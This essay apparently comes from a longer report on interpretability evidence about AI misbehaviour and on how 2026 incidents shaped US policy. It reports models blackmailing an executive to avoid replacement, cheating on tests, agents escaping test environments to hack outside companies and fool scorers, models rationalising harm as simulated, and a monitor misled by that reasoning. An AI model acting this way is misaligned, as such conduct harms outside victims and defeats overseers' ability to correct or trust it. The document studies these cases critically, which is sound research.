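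Steering can test whether a model uses a pattern in its activations. Researchers strengthen, weaken or replace the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but they found a pattern linked to it in the activations. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

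Strong enough steering may cause behaviour that would never occur without it, so it shows what a pattern can cause, which may differ from what the pattern caused in a particular case. Stanton's experiments had a similar limit, because he put asbestos fibres directly on the lining of rats' lungs.

A natural language autoencoder turns activations into sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the score is:

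1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions contained a good deal of information about the activations.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which a description can help with even if some of its statements are false. In one case, the autoencoder's description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby points in the text. They could check this only for claims about the text in front of the model, because there is no record of what a model suspected.

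They also tried editing descriptions and turning them back into activations. Claude normally completed a couplet with "rabbit", but when they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, it wrote a different rhyme. This worked only about half the time.

The J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, produces single words. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation *h* at one layer of the model would change the activations at the final layer, where the model chooses its words. They average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

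*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

They can then apply *J* to any activation from that layer and list the words that activation makes the model most likely to say, now or later. Because of the averaging, the list reflects the activation's general effect rather than its effect in one sentence.

The lens produces a list of words without grammar. If the list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader has to guess how they are related, and some lists make no sense. The lens also detects only concepts that have a short name in the model's vocabulary. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model can do well-practised tasks without using the patterns the lens detects, so the lens might also miss well-practised misbehaviour.

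### Blackmail from the outside

In June 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues), which tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it, and that the same executive is having an affair. These are some of the blackmail rates:

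| Model | Company | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such case in real use. The figures show that many models would blackmail someone under these conditions, but not how often the conditions arise.

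Lynch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that this was a test. The first rate is about 8.5 times the second, but this is a correlation. Something else about a run, such as more cautious reasoning at the start, could have made the model both more likely to write that this was a test and less likely to blackmail the executive.

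### Blackmail from the inside

Later researchers tested this by changing the activations. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs of similar scenarios. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" near the start, before the model had written anything, and "leverage" as it read about the affair. The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments that suggested a test, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation":

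| | Activations unchanged | Test-related patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

If removing the patterns had made no difference, the chance of all 13 cases falling in the second group would be about 1 in 10,000, assuming the runs were independent. So recognising the test was probably one cause of the model's good behaviour. But the model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, usually saying that blackmail is wrong, so it was not the only cause. Removing 28 patterns at once may also have disturbed something besides the model's recognition of the test.

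Reading the chain of thought would have given a strong hint here, since the model usually wrote that it was being tested. Internal evidence is more useful when a model doesn't write this. In one run of a similar scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the autoencoder's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

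Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't verify that the model suspected a test, so they checked whether the autoencoder's signal changed when it should. The signal appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. It also appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. This suggests that the signal can reflect the subject of a conversation rather than the model's view of its own situation.

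Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) looks at a different possible cause of blackmail. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, then fed the stories back to it and recorded the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion. These patterns responded to more than emotional words. When a user's message reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous, although only the number changed.

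An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22% of runs. The "desperate" pattern became stronger as the model wrote about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. To test whether the link was causal, the researchers steered the model. Strengthening "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of "anger" also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

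The same patterns affected cheating on programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased the cheating, but in some runs the model's chain of thought still looked calm and methodical. This is probably the best evidence so far that an internal pattern can push a model towards bad behaviour without leaving a sign in the text.

It is less certain what to call the pattern. Anthropic describes it as "functional emotions", without claiming that the model feels anything, but *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support for that description. The paper points out that human emotions have variable neural signatures, while the patterns in Claude are consistent, and that human emotions reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation in ways the patterns don't.

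An accurate name for the pattern would matter to someone trying to prevent blackmail. Researchers extracted it from stories about desperate people, so it could also reflect deadlines, danger or melodramatic writing, and steering with it might increase blackmail in any of these cases. The experiment establishes that the pattern influences the behaviour. Calling it "desperate" is an interpretation, though the painkiller test and the effect of "calm" make it a reasonable one.

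### The tests that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in records that its first search had missed.

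In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it concluded that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

In its July account, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. It said that the models had acted on a false belief, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in how the models were disposed to behave). It was also somewhat reassured that the third model, which was an unreleased research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

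In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew much of this. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

Some of the evidence came from comparing Mythos 5 with copies of itself. Researchers showed the copies each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79% of the results. In the original run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as signs of the real internet. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody had asked the original model to judge each result. But the model had not simply overlooked the question, since it had described 72% of the results as part of a simulation.

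Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions were less consistent. It acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of its answers soon after it decided to publish the software, but in almost none by the time it published. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note, and 13% of the time when they didn't. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time.

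### What resampling changed

If Mythos 5 went ahead because it was convinced that nothing was real, evidence to the contrary should have made it hesitate. Researchers returned it to the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. They did a similar experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target:

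| Model | What researchers added | How often it acted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | A plain statement that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| | A record showing an established business | 67% |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| | An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

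Opus 4.7 had written from the start that the company was real, so it isn't surprising that more evidence of this made no difference. It had assumed it had permission, and evidence against that assumption usually stopped it.

The results for Mythos 5 are harder to reconcile with the July account. The added evidence changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did, so its stated belief can't have been the main reason it continued. The July account was still partly right, because the model did drop its original plan when told plainly that the system was real. In 22% of those runs, though, it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

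Momentum may explain some of this. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since then.

Resampling also undermined the reassuring part of the July account. When researchers re-ran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. If each further ten steps carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 steps. If the same cause kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

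None of these experiments required looking at the model's activations, and neither did the best evidence about how training contributed. Anthropic's researchers gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more exercises in respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. The researchers couldn't find a single root cause, but this intervention is evidence that different training would have helped.

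### What the activations added

The researchers then checked whether the activations matched what the models had written. Besides the autoencoder, they used a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. These were the main results:

| What researchers looked for | Where they looked | How often they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" | Sentences in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparison text |
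| Descriptions indicating that something was real | Actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation | 44 of 234 (19%) |
| Descriptions of making excuses | Answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated | 103 of 2,430 (4%) |
| The same | Answers in which the research model said it would not attack a real target, but continued | 10 of 210 (5%) |

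Anthropic concluded that these results "weakly suggest" that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems about right. A small mismatch between the two sets of sentences could produce the first difference, a ratio of only 1.4. The 19% figure looks more impressive, but its value as evidence depends on how often the autoencoder would produce the same output for a model that had no doubts.

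The descriptions of making excuses also have an innocent explanation, which Anthropic itself offers. In those answers the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text. When the research model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop, researchers found no reliable sign of excuses. But this fits the innocent explanation too, since those answers contained no argument for continuing.

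The internal results agree with the answers to the follow-up questions, which makes them somewhat more credible. But Anthropic could have reached nearly the same conclusions about the models' behaviour without them. Its researchers say they trust the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, because relying on the chain of thought had misled them in July.

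The claim that everything was simulated also misled an automated monitor, another AI model that reviews records for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the records included its written reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions.

### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic's tests before release had not found a problem this serious, so the company built simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. But in every harmful run the model had written that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake, and this time it was correct. The simulations therefore can't measure how often it would do the same if it were wrong.

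The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before, although it often said, when researchers asked it separately, that an attack would be harmful.

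This strengthens Anthropic's findings because it comes from another organisation and a different incident. In both investigations, the model's statements about harm were a poor guide to whether it would act harmfully. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. As with blackmail, some of the improvement may come from the models recognising the test.

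### Dead salmon and false alarms

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in the fish's brain. The scanner measures thousands of small regions, and the analysis had not corrected for the number that would appear active by chance. If researchers test 10,000 inactive regions, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing active, they should expect about ten false positives.

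*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Several common methods, including probes, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random settings. The J-lens gives a list of words for every layer at every point in a text, so someone who searches thousands of lists for "secret" or "fraud" may well find those words in a harmless model. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

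Some of the research on Claude includes such comparisons. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to cheat and then gave it ordinary programming tasks. As it began them, the J-lens showed words like "fake" and "secretly", which almost never appeared in a comparison model. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, steering away from the supposed reward changed the answers more than steering in a random direction did.

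A real pattern can also have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined networks small enough to search thoroughly. It found that different parts of the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could fit several accounts of what it was computing. Intervening on the network did not always show which account was right. Models like Claude are much larger, so an explanation that passes every test may still have rivals nobody has thought of. Sceptics of statistics made the same complaint about confounders, but for these explanations there is no equivalent of Cornfield's inequality to limit how many rivals remain.

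Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in its tests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Suppose a model gives a million responses and 100 are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. The probe would still be useful for choosing which records to read, but one alarm would not justify accusing a model of lying.

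### Finding faults that researchers have planted

Researchers can test these tools by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Three of four teams discovered the fault. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its activations and search its training data, so the result doesn't show how much seeing the activations helped.

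Later tools did better on the same model. The J-lens showed "reward" or "bias" even when someone asked the model an unrelated question, and showed neither word in a comparison model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that AI investigators with an autoencoder found the problem's cause more often than those without one, and could do so without the training data.

The autoencoder has also helped to find a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. Researchers used this internal evidence as a lead and searched the training data for examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. They found some, which confirmed the guess.

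Results across many planted faults are less encouraging. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an AI investigator different tools for finding them. Tools for reading activations sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for questioning the model from outside. Some tools that worked well in separate tests didn't help the investigator, so finding a signal in the activations was easier than using it to identify the hidden behaviour.

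## Which evidence about AI has moved policymakers so far?

American officials have responded mostly to what AI systems have done, or could clearly do, and hardly at all to what researchers have found inside them. Laboratory demonstrations in 2025 worried some legislators but changed little. The White House reconsidered its dislike of safety testing in 2026, when one model became good enough at hacking to look like a threat to national security. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems, and a series of bills, letters and investigations followed.

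### The blackmail experiment reaches Congress

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Trump officials had commonly thought fears about AI were greatly overstated.

That June, a House committee on competition with China questioned Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. He worried that a computer might turn on its owner and use the owner's banking data (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do and publish this research, and suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour.

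Dunn then asked whether a model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic had shown how someone could build such a "sleeper agent", and that checking one model for this behavior would take a team about a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

Dunn could see why the experiment might matter to him without an account of Claude's activations. His colleague Dusty Johnson thought the day's testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". But their alarm didn't lead directly to regulation. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the hearing as encouraging, but noted that Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress later dropped that plan. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi complained that Clark had raised the blackmail findings himself and then reassured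 everyone about them.

Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people".

A sceptic could reasonably find that suspicious, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, already did. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of frightening the government into rules that would suit the company. In April 2026 Sacks attacked the study directly. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him as saying that the researchers had rewritten the prompt more than 200 times to get blackmail, that they had left the model no other logical choice, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

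Sacks asked much the same question regulators had asked about saccharin, whether a laboratory result applies outside the laboratory. The researchers had already largely conceded his last two points. More laboratory experiments showing blackmail would not have answered him, even if the rate had been very high.

The laboratory work did influence one bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the incidents the bill covers include "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding what a system can do. Researchers had studied such behaviour mainly in tests. A year later, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the bill.

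### A model that was good at hacking

Real attacks got policymakers' attention more quickly. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that a spying campaign had used AI, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The House Homeland Security Committee then asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify about the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*.

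On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked an order requiring safety tests, but by May 2026 his officials were discussing a formal government review of new models. Platformer attributes the change to Claude Mythos, a model so capable of finding ways to break into software that the government considered it a security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to about 120. House members also saw a demonstration of the model, and Government Executive (2026) reports that they discussed safeguards, Chinese access to chips and Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department.

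Trump then signed an order creating voluntary government tests of the most advanced models, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports.

Officials were afraid of what Mythos would do for a hostile user, so nobody had to show that the model was deceptive or disobedient. The evidence about Mythos was much easier to accept than the blackmail study because anyone can check whether a break-in works without interpreting the model's motives.

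Other things had changed besides the model. Sacks, who tried to stop the order, had recently left his post as the president's main adviser on AI. The administration was in a separate quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models. In June a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary led to the takedown of Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). It is hard to say how much the takedown was about security and how much it was about the company.

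### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later gave senators most of the figures below. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports them. The last row comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* describes.

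| | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI launched | 10,000 |
| Agents that joined a shared message board | 1,200 |
| Messages and files they exchanged | More than 70,000 |
| Agents that took part in the break-in | 700 |
| Hostile actions that Hugging Face recovered, 9–13 July | 17,600 |

The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and were trying to hide it. METR investigator Ajeya Cotra told Platformer that most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, not to find the answers. The scorer never read the records of what the agents had done, so this effort was pointless. METR searched the records and found only three to six agents that even briefly considered alerting a person.

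The investigators inferred these motives from what the agents had done and written. This is stronger evidence than a model's later explanation of its reasons, because the agents were writing to each other while they worked. But some of the agents had experimented with altering their records.

Part of Sacks's objection didn't apply to the incident. Nobody had rewritten a prompt 200 times to make agents attack Hugging Face, and the victim was a real company. But the attack began in a test of hacking skills, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, and an unreleased prototype was mainly responsible, so the incident doesn't show how often the products people use every day would do anything similar.

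People disagreed about how to describe the incident to the public. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the groups of agents on the message board "civilizations", and critics complained that this drew attention away from OpenAI's poor security. Fortune (2026) sided partly with Patel because human terms make the incident easier for non-specialists to follow, though they also make the poor security easier to overlook.

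### Bills within days

By 22 July Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was calling for mandatory independent testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). The next day House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill directly to the Hugging Face break-in. Six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

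An August opinion piece on the same site, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), argued for a kill switch without explaining why the agents acted as they did. It pointed out that a person who did the same thing would have committed a felony.

The Senate moved more slowly. On 10 September, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Both cited the breach of Hugging Face (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). On 16 September, Bernie Sanders was due to hold a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Cotra among the speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The same day, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding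 safety standards, basing its case on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers (ARI, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had also begun an investigation that summer. In October, CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It can succeed in such an investigation without establishing why a model misbehaved, if it finds that a company misled its customers. Tobacco companies' internal documents changed the argument over cigarettes in a similar way, by showing that the companies had misled their customers.

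Officials mostly cited individual incidents, without rates. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many runs went well. Anthropic did publish a total, and its search of 141,006 test runs for similar break-ins initially found three, or about one in 47,000. A sceptic could call that rate reassuring, but a company that runs millions of agents could not, because it would mean about 21 break-ins per million runs.

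The closest parallel in the older disputes may be the refinery deaths of 1924, which also brought a quick response without showing how common the danger was.

### What the witnesses cited

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Painter (2026) opened *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* by saying that policymakers need reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". The other witnesses were Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Paul Ohm, a law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos.

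The table counts the passages in Kokotajlo's five-minute statement, which he published in full in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). It also includes what reporters and the witnesses recounted of the other testimony. Another reader might divide the passages slightly differently. The witnesses also submitted longer written statements.

| Kind of evidence | Kokotajlo's statement | Other witnesses |
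|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 5 passages | Painter and Hobbhahn on recent agent incidents; Gaudette on an attack on a water utility |
| Test results | 2 passages, both on why tests mislead | Hobbhahn on deceptive models and rising abilities |
| Chain of thought | 1 passage, on its decline | Hobbhahn on reasoning that people cannot read |
| Internal evidence | None | None reported |

Kokotajlo used the incident to argue against relying on tests. The agents had apparently received some training in good behaviour and scored reasonably well on tests of it, but they still attacked Hugging Face. He added that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about their behaviour elsewhere.

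Hobbhahn relied more on test results, mainly to show how fast models were improving. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), he gives the example of some code for training a small model, which Claude made three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Gaudette's example was an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which the attacker used an AI system to try thousands of password combinations quickly. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The AI was helping its user, so research into hidden motives in AI systems would have been of little use to the utility.

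Anthropic had published its findings about Claude's activations during real incidents that same month. The witnesses had little reason to mention them, since they were weaker evidence than Claude's actions and writing. The Hugging Face investigators also had limited access. Kokotajlo said that METR could examine only one of several incidents and had spent just six days at OpenAI. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would produce much better evidence about causes.

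Some of the proposed laws would avoid the question of causes altogether. Hawley summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it", and Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if no one proves it was careless. Ohm also warned that many criminal laws require proof of intent, which is difficult to apply to an AI system. A prosecutor might one day want internal evidence to prove intent, but a person suing under strict liability would need much less of it.

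### Reasoning that people cannot read

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. A year earlier, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and they could not fully understand it.

Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such systems. Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable solution yet. They could train other models to translate, but he called that "very brittle". One of his recommendations was that companies preserve the chain of thought while people can still read it, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

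Interpretability would have been most relevant at this point in the hearing, because if researchers can no longer read a model's reasoning, they will need another way to follow it. But a natural language autoencoder is also a model trained to translate, so a version of Hobbhahn's objection would apply to it.

Officials have mentioned AI's inner workings mainly to say how little anyone understands them. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) quotes the White House's July 2025 plan, which called them "poorly understood". The plan recommended investing in interpretability, partly because the armed forces and intelligence agencies can't easily rely on unpredictable systems, but it also promised to remove burdensome regulation. In September 2026, by contrast, Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause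 advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules, on the grounds that company leaders admit they "do not fully understand the technology".

Sanders treated an incomplete understanding of the mechanism as a reason to stop AI companies, whereas tobacco companies had treated it as a reason to wait for more research before acting. They differed partly over who has to prove what, as participants did at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol.

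### China, a "hoax" and the suspicion of marketing

Much of the resistance came from concern about competition with other countries and did not depend on disputing the evidence. At the September hearing Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage. Someone can believe everything Painter said about the agents and still hold this view, so a fuller explanation of the agents' behaviour would not refute it.

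Gallego gave the best reply to it at the hearing. He doubted that a government that restricts the internet as tightly as China's would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. That makes China less likely to ignore the danger, though it could still develop AI quickly under strict control.

President Trump was more dismissive at first. The Associated Press reported on 14 September, in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, that he used that word for fears that AI would destroy humanity. Two weeks later the White House announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". In early November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. But his policy had changed less than his tone. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of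 robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

Other critics suspected that companies were advertising how powerful their models were. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* found it hard not to read Anthropic's July disclosure partly as marketing, especially when the company noted that its newest model had behaved best. That comparison did not hold up in Anthropic's own later tests. The suspicion is weaker for the OpenAI incident, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack itself and had no reason to exaggerate the attacker's abilities, and because OpenAI faced a lawsuit, a Senate investigation and subpoenas afterwards.

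### Too many causes at once

Hawley's investigation shows how hard it is to attribute a policymaker's action to any one piece of evidence. He opened it seven weeks after the first reports of the hack, but only two days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. OpenAI had published its technical report on the hack in late August. The Associated Press thought that legislators were responding to both the resignation and the hack, and the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* also connects the two. Over the same period, models were becoming more capable and the public was paying more attention.

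The kill switch bill came before Coxon's resignation, and the White House turned towards testing about two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the later events cannot have prompted these moves. But even a bill that appears within days of an incident may already have been in preparation, with its sponsors waiting for an occasion to introduce it.

There is also less sign of policymakers changing their minds than the amount of activity suggests. Ten months before the incident, Hawley had already sponsored a bill to test AI systems. Most of the other Republicans on his subcommittee still put competition with China first after hearing about the incident in detail. The incident clearly put AI agents on the agenda, much as the 2021 emails to state legislators drew attention to AI without showing that the legislators agreed with what the emails said. By early December 2026, none of the bills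 described here appeared to have become law.

The Trump administration is the clearest case of sceptics changing course, and it did so in response to a demonstration of what a model could do. Internal evidence might also have persuaded them, but hardly anyone had shown them any, and the findings available by then were not strong enough for a fair test.

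## Would internal findings persuade sceptics more than behaviour does?

Internal findings alone probably wouldn't persuade sceptics more than behaviour does. Sceptical policymakers are more likely to act on something harmful that an AI model has done than on a pattern in its activations, which few of them could check. Internal findings may still help people agree on what an incident means. No experiment has compared how the two kinds of evidence affect policymakers, so each side relies on argument, historical examples and the events of 2026.

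### Greenblatt's argument that evidence must end in behaviour

Safety researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Ryan Greenblatt's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) considers how anyone could prove misalignment to people who would then have to do something expensive, such as withdrawing the model.

Suppose researchers train a tool to report honestly what a model expects to happen, and it indicates that an action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. Nobody can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that such a finding would persuade the people who matter, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support. He has the same doubt about a probe that gives higher scores when a model gets a fake chance to escape.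 He uses "behaviour" to mean a truly dangerous action, as his colleague Buck Shlegeris confirmed in the comments, and warns that even this may not persuade them.

He does see several uses for internal methods:

- They can help researchers find an input that makes the model do something people recognise as terrible. But researchers who search hard enough could make any model look bad.
- They can support one interpretation of an action. If a model sabotaged some safety research, its activations might help to show whether it did so on purpose.
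- They can trigger a commitment that people have already made, such as a contract that requires a company to act when a detector gives a certain result.

IARC's rules work like such a contract. IARC had already agreed that strong mechanistic evidence could make up for limited human evidence, so nobody had to argue the point again for ethylene oxide.

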